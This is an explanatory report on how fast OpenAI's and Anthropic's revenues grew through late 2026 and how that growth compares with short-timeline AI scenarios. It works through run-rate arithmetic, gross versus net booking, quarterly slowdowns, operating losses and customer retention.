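# AI company revenue: what short-timeline scenarios predicted and what was reported

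## What counts as revenue, and what counts as a short timeline?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, earn their money by selling the use of large AI models. Individuals can pay a monthly subscription, and many businesses pay by the token, a small unit of the text or code that a model reads and writes. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives OpenAI's reported revenue for 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, as $28 million. By You and Bye's count, the two companies together were earning at a rate of more than $100 billion a year by August 2026.

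Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and progress to speed up sharply after that. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, where AI automates AI research during 2027. OpenBrain stands for whichever real company is in the lead. A company on that path needs enormous amounts of compute (computing capacity, mostly specialised chips), which somebody has to pay for. Such scenarios therefore imply that the leading companies earn tens and then hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Outsiders can check this each year, long before they can tell whether the rest of the scenario is right.

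### Why anyone watches revenue

Businesses that pay by the token can cut their spending next month if a model isn't worth the price, so their payments are fairly good evidence that people are using the models for work they value. A high test score is weaker evidence, because it costs customers nothing and may be of no use to them. You and Bye treat revenue figures this way, as a practical measure of how useful today's AI is.

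Anthropic's revenue is imperfect evidence, because some of it comes from companies with an interest in its success. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and resell its models, and Amazon and Google also own large stakes in it. Critics have complained of "circular deals", in which the same firms put money into Anthropic and get it back. The complaint applies more to the cloud companies' revenue than to Anthropic's. Amazon's investment returns to Amazon when Anthropic rents its data centres, whereas Claude sales through Amazon's platform go to customers who wanted Claude. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic also lists all three companies as its own customers.

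Revenue also pays for compute, though Anthropic's has covered its compute bill only recently. In the first quarter of 2025, the company took in 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, and investors had to cover the rest. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Less than a third of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the remainder went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, which is the spending that matters in a scenario of automated research.

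Anthropic has already signed contracts that assume much more revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that its commitments for future purchases and leases, nearly all of them for compute, came to $900.9 billion at the end of September 2026, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months. The amount due in those twelve months is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the longer commitments.

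Revenue can also understate what AI systems can do. Anthropic says it has more demand than it has the compute to serve, so its sales partly reflect how many chips it could get. A model that does research inside the company that built it brings in no revenue until that research leads to something the company can sell. A lab could in principle automate much of its own work before this affected its sales.

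### Recognised revenue and run rate

In November 2026, a single filing gave Anthropic's revenue as $17 billion, $33.2 billion and $81 billion. The $17 billion was revenue for the quarter that ended on September 30, and the $33.2 billion was revenue for the first nine months of the year. Both are *recognised revenue*, which is money that a company books for a past period under accounting rules. It appears in audited accounts or in a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The $81 billion was a *run rate*, also known as annualised revenue or, loosely, ARR. A company calculates a run rate by scaling up the revenue of a recent short period, often a month, to a full year.

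Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 (364 days) and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Reuters Breakingviews reported this formula in May 2026 from an unnamed source, whom Willison (2026) quotes, and the share filing later confirmed it. A company with $1 billion of usage charges in those 28 days and $250 million of monthly subscriptions would report a run rate of $16 billion ($13 billion plus $3 billion). If a few customers spent an extra $100 million on a one-time job during that period, the run rate would rise by $1.3 billion, even though the company would receive the $100 million only once.

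Anthropic warns that its run rate is neither a forecast nor a substitute for revenue under GAAP, the American accounting standard, and that nobody outside the company has verified it. The run rate can also swing with holidays and include charges to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. It is still the best available measure of current sales for a company growing this fast, because last year's accounts are badly out of date. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its run rate, which comes from company statements and press reports, is often the only figure available.

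For a company that does not grow, run rate and yearly revenue are the same number. Growth pulls them apart, and a little calculus gives the size of the gap. Write *R* for the run rate at the end of the year and *g* for the factor by which it grew over the year. If growth was steady, then at a moment *t* in the year (0 on January 1, 1 on December 31) the run rate stood at *R* × *g*^(*t* − 1). The year's revenue is the area under that curve from 0 to 1:

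revenue for the year = *R* × (1 − 1/*g*) / ln *g*

With tenfold growth the fraction is 0.9 / 2.303, or 39%. With threefold growth it is 0.667 / 1.099, or 61%.

| Growth of the run rate over the year | Year's revenue as a share of the year-end run rate |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 88% |
| 2-fold | 72% |
| 3-fold | 61% |
| 5-fold | 50% |
| 10-fold | 39% |

A company that grows tenfold in a year and ends it at a run rate of $100 billion has earned only $39 billion that year. A forecast of "$100 billion in 2026" is therefore much bolder if it means the year's revenue than if it means the run rate in December, and forecasters do not always say which they mean. A forecaster who confuses the two is wrong by a factor of up to two and a half in dollars, but by only about five months in time. At tenfold growth, the year's revenue equals the run rate the company reached in early August, and at threefold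 growth, the run rate it reached in mid-July.

Real growth is less steady than the formula assumes. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, by You and Bye's figures. Steady growth over the year would imply recognised revenue of about $3.6 billion, or 40% of the year-end run rate. The company booked $4.6 billion, or 51%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Much of the growth probably came early. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, an annual pace of $5.5 billion, compared with about $4 billion under steady growth. The conversion is good enough to keep someone from treating a run rate as a year's revenue, but too rough to settle a dispute over 10 or 20%.

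The gap is smaller over a single quarter because revenue has less time to grow. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is about $67.8 billion. Ehsan calculates a run rate of roughly $71 billion at the end of that quarter. The $81 billion figure is from a month later.

### Gross and net booking

Businesses can buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic books the full price as revenue (*gross* booking) and records the fee as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI books only its own share of certain sales of this kind (*net* booking).

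Suppose two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, sell identical products to identical customers. Each sells $60 million directly and $40 million through a cloud platform, which keeps a quarter of those sales, or $10 million. Alder reports gross revenue of $100 million and counts the platform's fee as a cost. Birch subtracts the fee first and reports net revenue of $90 million. Both have $90 million left for chips and salaries, but Alder's reported revenue is 11% higher. If half of the direct sales moved to the platform, the fee would rise to $17.5 million. Alder would still report $100 million, but Birch would report $82.5 million, even though no customer was using the product any less.

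The rule depends on which company is the *principal* in a sale, meaning the one that controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, and which is the *agent*. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), points out that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers without either necessarily being wrong. Anthropic still books revenue gross in its prospectus, according to Collins's *Anthropic, First Read* (2026).

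Before the prospectus came out, an unnamed source told Axios that net booking would reduce Anthropic's revenue figure by 6 to 10%. The prospectus suggests a larger reduction. Fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That increase alone equals about 17% of the $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. Sales through the three cloud companies made up 48% of that revenue. If those companies had received the whole $2.7 billion, they would be keeping about a third of what their customers pay for Claude, which seems high. Some of the money presumably went to other partners, so the true effect of net booking may lie between the two estimates.

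Even the larger deduction, 17%, leaves Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in late summer 2026. It reduces Anthropic's figure from $65 billion to $54 billion, and OpenAI's is a little over $40 billion. The deduction hardly changes growth rates either. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year before, and subtracting a sixth of it as fees, while assuming there were none in 2025, still leaves a multiple of nearly 12. The accounting method matters most when a forecast names a round number. The combined run rate of $105 billion that You and Bye give for August 2026 adds Anthropic's gross figure to OpenAI's partly net one. With Anthropic on a net basis, the total falls to between $94 billion and $101 billion, so whether the two companies had passed $100 billion by then depends on the accounting method.

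### Whose revenue?

Forecasts also differ in whose revenue they count. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's run rate was a little over $40 billion and Anthropic's was reportedly $65 billion, or about $105 billion combined. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated the whole generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion as of June. Someone who wrote only "AI revenue" could have meant any of these.

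A forecast about *one named company* is the easiest to check but the least informative about AI as a whole, because a company can grow by taking customers from a rival. AI 2027 uses *the leading company*, which can change. OpenAI led in August 2025 with a run rate of $13 billion, and Anthropic led a year later. As a result, the leader's revenue grew fivefold over a period in which OpenAI's tripled. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Extending "the trend" into 2027 requires choosing among these growth rates, and that choice will affect the forecast more than most other disagreements will.

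You and Bye prefer to measure *OpenAI and Anthropic combined*, because one company overtaking the other doesn't affect the total. The two account for most of what specialised model developers earn, since every other such company You and Bye found earned less than $1 billion a year. Revenue for *the whole industry* is larger and harder to measure. When a software firm builds a product on Claude, its customers pay the firm and the firm pays Anthropic, so adding the two companies' revenues counts some of the same money twice. Exponential View tries to remove this double counting, so its $175 billion figure is an estimate, not a total taken from a set of accounts.

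### Short timelines, long timelines and the milestones between

In this field, "timelines" are beliefs about when AI will reach some level of ability. People with *short timelines* think AI able to automate AI research will probably arrive within about two or three years, while people with *long timelines* think it is probably a decade or more away. Many people hold views in between. Most forecasters spread their probability over many years, and when they name a single date, it is the middle of that spread. Whether a timeline is short also depends on when the forecast was made. Someone who in April 2025 expected automated research in 2027 had short timelines, and so does someone who at the end of 2026 expects it in 2029, but revenue in 2026 bears differently on the two forecasts.

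Forecasters also predict dates for different events. An *automated coder* is AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This hypothetical choice is about the AI's value, so the AI need not do everything an engineer does. The company may still want people to decide what to build and to check the result. A *superhuman AI researcher* is much more capable and does every part of AI research better than the best human researchers, including choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results.

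An automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher might arrive years apart, or only months apart if automated coders speed up the remaining work as much as some forecasters expect. Two people who agree about the pace of progress can therefore give very different dates because they are forecasting different milestones. Others forecast "artificial general intelligence", a term with many definitions. Some of these cover nearly all paid work, which requires much more than skill at AI research. Of these milestones, the automated coder is the closest to products that customers already pay for.

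## How fast have OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues grown?

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 800 times as much. OpenAI was the larger company until the spring of 2026 and has grown more slowly, though its run rate roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic's revenue figures are easier to check because the company has published accounts and OpenAI hasn't.

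### The record so far

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, with the US securities regulator on October 26. An independent auditor has to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, so the revenue figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are as reliable as company figures get. The quarterly figures for 2026 are a little less reliable, because US rules let a company leave accounts for part of a year unaudited.

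Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's 2023 revenue. Revenue rose 1,089% to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), which implies $386 million for 2024. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports $11.56 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $4.73 billion for the first. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which cites an amended version of the prospectus.

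Anthropic's run rates up to May 2026 come from its own announcements. In early September, AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found no company statement newer than the May figure of $47 billion, so the $65 billion figure for July relies on unnamed people. The original prospectus left the run rate blank. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results but no revenue for October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Later that month, Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion as of October 31.

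News reports put OpenAI's revenue at about $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025. The formula for turning run rates into yearly revenue gives a rough check on these figures. The two companies' combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, according to You and Bye, and nearly all of that was OpenAI's. OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled to about $6 billion by the end of the year, which implies revenue of $3.6 billion, very close to the reported figure. In 2025 it rose from $6 billion to $20 billion, which implies revenue of $11.6 billion. That is 11% below the reported figure, about as close as the formula usually gets.

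In the table, "audited" and "filed" figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, and the "filed" ones are unaudited. "Stated" figures were given publicly by the company or one of its officers. "Press" figures come from news reports, mostly citing unnamed people.

| Period or date | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Year's revenue | $41 million (audited) | – |
| 2024 | Year's revenue | $386 million (audited) | $3.7 billion (press) |
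| End of 2024 | Run rate | $1 billion (stated) | $6 billion (stated) |
| 2025 | Year's revenue | $4.59 billion (audited) | $13 billion (press) |
| End of 2025 | Run rate | $9 billion (stated) | Over $20 billion (stated) |
| January–March 2026 | Quarter's revenue | $4.73 billion (filed) | – |
| April 2026 | Run rate | Over $30 billion (stated) | – |
| Late May 2026 | Run rate | Over $47 billion (stated) | – |
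| April–June 2026 | Quarter's revenue | $11.56 billion (filed) | $6.7 billion (press) |
| End of July (Anthropic), August (OpenAI) | Run rate | $65 billion (press) | Over $40 billion (press) |
| July–September 2026 | Quarter's revenue | $16.96 billion (filed) | $10 billion (press) |
| End of September 2026 | Run rate | – | Nearly $70 billion (press), corrected to nearly $50 billion (stated) |
| End of October 2026 | Run rate | $81 billion (stated) | – |
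| End of November 2026 | Run rate | – | $50 billion (press) |

Leaks about Anthropic's quarterly revenue have been accurate. In August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in Bloomberg that second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, based on documents Anthropic had shown prospective investors. The company later reported $11.56 billion in a filing. Bloomberg put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion a few days before Anthropic filed a figure of $16.96 billion. This is some reason to believe the leaked quarterly revenue figures for OpenAI too, although no filing has confirmed them yet.

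### Why $46 billion and $65 billion can both be right

Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, was $46 billion a year. By the end of July, its annual run rate was reportedly $65 billion, 41% higher. Most of the difference is because the run rate is from a later date, when revenue had grown further.

Quarterly revenue averages sales over three months, so for a growing company it roughly matches the pace of sales in the middle of the quarter, here mid-May. Anthropic's run rate is based on sales over the previous 28 days, so the $47 billion that Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) dates to late May also reflects sales around mid-May. The accounts and the company's announcement therefore agree to within a few percent. The $65 billion reflects sales around mid-July, two months later. To reach it, Anthropic would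 have had to grow by almost 20% a month, less than its rate of nearly 40% a month since December.

This agreement is good evidence that Anthropic stated its run rates honestly, but not that every claim people made about them was correct. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* said the run rate was doubling about every six weeks. The run rate grew from $9 billion to $47 billion in 21 weeks, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every nearly nine weeks.

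### Was OpenAI ever at $70 billion?

On October 8, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, correcting the figure of nearly $70 billion that several news outlets had reported in late September. The higher figure would have meant that OpenAI had grown by about 70% in less than two months, from a little over $40 billion in August, and had caught up with Anthropic.

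Explanations for the missing $20 billion differ. Mills's sources told her that OpenAI had recalculated its revenue by Anthropic's gross method because investors wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) repeats a similar explanation from a CNBC source, who said the higher figure, $68 billion in CNBC's version, included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. But Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* says that investors calculated the figure themselves, by applying the 70% revenue growth they had heard about to August's $40 billion, which gives $68 billion.

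The first explanation requires OpenAI's partners to keep a very large share of what they sell. Booking sales gross adds that share back to revenue, so it would have to be about $20 billion a year. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of each dollar it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). If OpenAI's partners kept 16%, they would have to sell $125 billion of its products a year. If they kept 80%, $25 billion of sales would be enough. OpenAI hasn't published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened. The second explanation has the advantage of producing CNBC's number exactly, though that may be a coincidence.

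The corrected figure is much better supported. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in a November interview that the company had ended the third quarter with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue. She is the only named source for any of these September figures. The quarter's revenue is also consistent with her figure. OpenAI told investors on November 10 that it had taken in $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is an annual pace of $40 billion in about the middle of August, which matches the run rate in earlier reports. Growing from there to $50 billion by the end of September is fast but believable.

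OpenAI's run rate then stopped growing for two months. It was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal article. The outlook must therefore have been a little over $60 billion. The Journal's sources mostly blamed a weak reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, after GPT-6 had sold well in September. The sources are unnamed, but someone promoting the company is less likely to share an unflattering number.

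### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, at $11.56 billion against $6.7 billion. Its run rate probably passed OpenAI's a little earlier. An estimate by You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March, and Anthropic announced in April that its own had passed $30 billion, which leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI.

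Some of Anthropic's lead is due to accounting, because it books cloud sales gross. The Reuters figure allows a better estimate of how much. If cloud partners keep 16% of the sales they handle, and those sales are about half of Anthropic's revenue, net booking would lower its total by 8%. That is within the 6 to 10% range given by Axios's source, and well below the 17% that the prospectus's figures for partner fees might suggest. An 8% deduction would reduce Anthropic's second-quarter revenue to $10.6 billion, still nearly 60% above OpenAI's. A 17% deduction would leave it more than 40% ahead. Anthropic would therefore have taken the lead under either method, though perhaps in a different month.

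Both companies' revenues grew by nearly half in the third quarter, and Anthropic's stayed at about 1.7 times OpenAI's. OpenAI narrowed the gap in September, but it widened again in October, when Anthropic's run rate rose to $81 billion and OpenAI's hardly changed.

### Did Anthropic slow down in the third quarter?

Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Ekonomist's Turkish report, *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), puts first-quarter growth at 132%. The half-year and full-year totals in the prospectus can be used to extend the series back into 2025.

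| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | about 70% | about $0.6 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

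(The growth figure in the first row is approximate. It uses Lipschultz and Metz's report that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was at least 14 times that of a year earlier, which implies about $0.8 billion for the second quarter of 2025.)

Anthropic's growth slowed. The lower percentage alone would be weak evidence, since percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars than it had in the second quarter. Still, 47% is almost the same as its growth rate at the end of 2025, when its revenue was about one-eighth as large. Four quarters at that rate would multiply revenue by 4.6. The faster growth in the first half of 2026 looks like the exception, and You and Bye suggest that a jump in the usefulness of coding agents in late 2025 may explain it.

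Lower prices explain part of the slowdown. Anthropic attributes about $600 million in lost revenue between the second and third quarters to discounts and cheaper new versions of its models. Adding this back would raise growth to 52% and the added revenue to $6 billion, which is still less than in the second quarter. Some customers presumably used Claude more when it got cheaper, so adding back the full $600 million probably overstates the effect of lower prices.

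Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks competition was the main cause. He argues that users disliked several of Anthropic's models from this period, that the company's rules on keeping customer data discouraged use of another, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Competition is the more convincing explanation, because a summer lull should have hurt OpenAI too, yet The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes the same months as a rebound from slower growth. A shortage of computing capacity may also have contributed. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and a company with spare capacity would have had little reason to do so. But some of that compute probably went to research.

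Growth may also have slowed because Anthropic lost revenue from customers who were breaking its terms. It estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or about $2 billion over nine months, came from customers it later found were doing so. Mint reports that some of that money probably came from other AI companies that were training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic has been trying to stop this, so some of the revenue may have disappeared during the third quarter. The effect is harder to measure because the prospectus doesn't break the figure down by quarter.

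Anthropic's run rate grew by only 4 or 5% a month between the middle of July and the middle of September, if Ehsan's estimate of $71 billion for the end of September is right. It then rose by 14% in October. Mowshowitz had predicted a fourth-quarter recovery before anyone outside the company knew the October figure.

Even after a good October, Anthropic's growth would have to speed up for its quarterly revenue to rise by 47% again. Fourth-quarter revenue would have to reach $24.9 billion, an average annual pace of almost $100 billion. The annual pace in October was $81 billion, so November and December would have to average about $109 billion. If Anthropic instead kept growing by 14% a month, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $23 billion, 37% more than in the third quarter.

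Investors knew about the slower quarter when they bought shares in Anthropic's November IPO, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* gives the offer price as $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 18 times its October run rate. The shares later fell below $83 but recovered. The high price implies that buyers expected growth to continue for years, though they had no more information about 2027 than other readers of the prospectus.

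### Did the companies buy their growth with losses?

A company can increase its revenue by selling its product for less than it costs to provide, but such growth would be poor evidence that AI is worth what it costs to run. Anthropic's headline loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 looks alarming in this respect. It is among the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

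Of this total, $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of convertible notes that Anthropic had issued to raise funds. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so they became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to the company. Almost none of the total was spent on serving customers.

The operating result is more useful here because it leaves out this charge. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.1 billion a year earlier. It lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter and made $974 million in the second. In the third quarter it lost $567 million, which included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its margin was –13% in the first quarter, 19% in the second and 15% in the third.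 Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half.

OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, up from a loss of $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and Business Standard. Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all of its costs, including research, while OpenAI's covers slightly less than half. OpenAI therefore depends far more than Anthropic does on investors to keep spending at its present rate. Its costs include training models that it has yet to release, so these losses don't mean that it sells ChatGPT at a loss.

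### The two companies combined

You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it grew 3.5-fold in about seven and a half months, a pace of 7.5-fold per year.

These growth rates are approximate. The companies' own figures for the end of 2024, $1 billion and $6 billion, total $7 billion, and using that total as the starting point would lower 2025 growth to 4.3-fold or less. The errors are too small to change the conclusion that growth accelerated.

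Adding the companies together makes the acceleration look larger than it was for either one separately. Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. In 2025 Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold and OpenAI's about 3.3-fold. If each had grown at the same rate in 2026, Anthropic would have gone from $9 billion to $81 billion and OpenAI from $20 billion to $67 billion. The total would have grown 5.1-fold, faster than in 2025, even though neither company's growth had accelerated.

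Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, while OpenAI's continued at about its usual rate of tripling each year. Anthropic accounted for about three-quarters of the roughly $76 billion that the two companies added between the end of 2025 and August. The combined series is therefore not strong evidence of a general AI boom, because its recent growth comes mostly from one company over about half a year.

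In August, You and Bye warned that growth within 2026 might already be slowing. The total nearly doubled in the first three months of the year, from $30 billion to about $55 billion, then took around four months to double again, which was still faster than in 2025. They cautioned against taking the calculation literally, because the dates and amounts in the reports are uncertain.

The figures published since then support the warning. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, so the combined run rate at the end of October was probably about $131 billion, 25% more than in August. The two combined totals are either two and a half or three months apart, so at this rate revenue would double in eight or nine months and grow between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold in a year. The combined run rate has grown at least that fast over every full year since the series began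 in 2024.

A few months is a short time to judge by, and these included a weak summer for Anthropic and a disappointing model from OpenAI. Growth could speed up again quickly if either company recovers. Revenue also grew so fast early in the year that 2026 will still be exceptional. By the end of October, the combined run rate was 4.4 times its January level, nearly matching the growth in all of 2025.

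## What are customers paying for?

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay for each piece of work Claude does. OpenAI built its business on monthly ChatGPT subscriptions, bought mostly by individuals. Someone with a $20 subscription pays the same amount however much they use ChatGPT. Businesses increasingly give work to an *agent*, a program in which a model plans a task, carries it out over many steps and checks the result. A business that pays for an agent by use pays more as it automates more work, including some it would otherwise pay an employee to do.

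### Tokens, subscriptions and seats

Software developers reach the models through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The AI company charges by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word on average. Suppose the price is $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A chatbot that reads a 1,000-token question and writes a 500-token answer costs the developer less than two cents. An agent that fixes a bug in a large program might read two million tokens, because it rereads the code at each step, and write 100,000. That costs $12.50, about 700 times as much. A few thousand engineers who run agents all day can therefore bring in more money than a million people who chat.

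Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee instead. Anthropic's individual plans are called Pro and Max, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains, and OpenAI's include ChatGPT Plus and the more expensive ChatGPT Pro. Companies can also buy subscriptions for their employees, called *seats*. An engineer can use a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code on a flat-fee plan, or an employer can pay for it by the token, so revenue figures for each billing method don't show how much each product earns.

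Anthropic's 2025 revenue consisted of about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a confidential draft. The company expects use-based revenue to remain "the substantial majority" of its total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

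The table's OpenAI figures are much older estimates by the forecasting company FutureSearch. "Disclosed" figures come from Anthropic's draft prospectus, and "stated" means the company announced the figure.

| Company and product | Date | Amount | Share of revenue | Source of amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, billed by use | 2025 | $3.8 billion | 83% | Disclosed |
| Anthropic, subscriptions | 2025 | $789 million | 17% | Disclosed |
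| Claude Code (included in both rows above) | September 2025 | Run rate over $500 million | 8–9% | Stated |
| OpenAI, consumer and business subscriptions | Mid-2024 | Run rate about $2.9 billion | 85% | Estimated |
| OpenAI, API | Mid-2024 | Run rate about $510 million | 15% | Estimated |

### How much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding?

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and by September the product's annual revenue run rate was over $500 million, out of roughly $6 billion for the whole company. If its share had stayed the same, Claude Code's run rate would have been about $5.5 billion to $6 billion by the third quarter of 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because coding agents seem to have driven much of the company's growth since September 2025.

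Claude Code also accounts for only part of what Anthropic earns from programming. Other companies build coding tools on Claude and pay for it through the API. Companies that use Claude in products unrelated to code, such as customer-service bots, pay the same way. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes this API business, which Anthropic calls the Claude Platform.

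Office work brings in much less per person than coding. People who use Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for something other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, or under $900 a year. Anthropic would need about 75 million of them to match its third-quarter pace of sales, which is implausibly many, so most of its revenue must come from programmers and from products built on the API. Coding in all its forms may well account for more than half of Anthropic's revenue, but that is a guess from indirect evidence.

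Anthropic is trying to repeat the success of Claude Code with Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files, operates applications and carries out office tasks. It released a preview in January 2026 and began merging Cowork with its chat application in September. Anthropic says that people took up Cowork faster than they took up Claude Code in the same period after release, but the $75 average suggests that office workers still delegate far less paid work to Claude than programmers do.

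### Large customers and 900% retention

In the twelve months to the end of September 2026, over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million (ANI, 2026). A year earlier, a little over 950 customers had reached $100,000 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

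These customers include all of the ten largest American companies by revenue and more than half of the largest 500. They paid $12 billion in the first half of 2026, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). That is an average of about $1 million each in six months, but roughly 10,000 of the 11,900 had spent less than $1 million over a full year.

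The number of $100,000 customers grew about 12.5-fold in a year, and Anthropic's revenue over the same twelve-month periods grew about 13-fold. If large customers' share of revenue stayed roughly the same, the average large customer spent about as much as before, and there were simply many more of them. Most of them were probably not new to Claude, to judge by Anthropic's *net revenue retention* of about 900%. This measure compares what a fixed group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier:

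- July–September 2025: a bank pays $70 and a shop pays $30, for a total of $100.
- July–September 2026: the bank pays $900 and the shop has left, for a total of $900.

Retention for this pair is 900%, even though half of the customers left. The calculation excludes anyone who began paying during the year, however much they spend.

Anthropic's definition, quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), excludes Pro and Max subscribers and counts every other customer who paid at least $1 in the earlier quarter. A company that spent $5 trying Claude in August 2025 and $5 million in August 2026 therefore counts as an existing customer that spent more, although most people would call it a new one. The measure is also a total, so a few very large increases can raise it a lot. OnlyCFO objects to this and would prefer a median.

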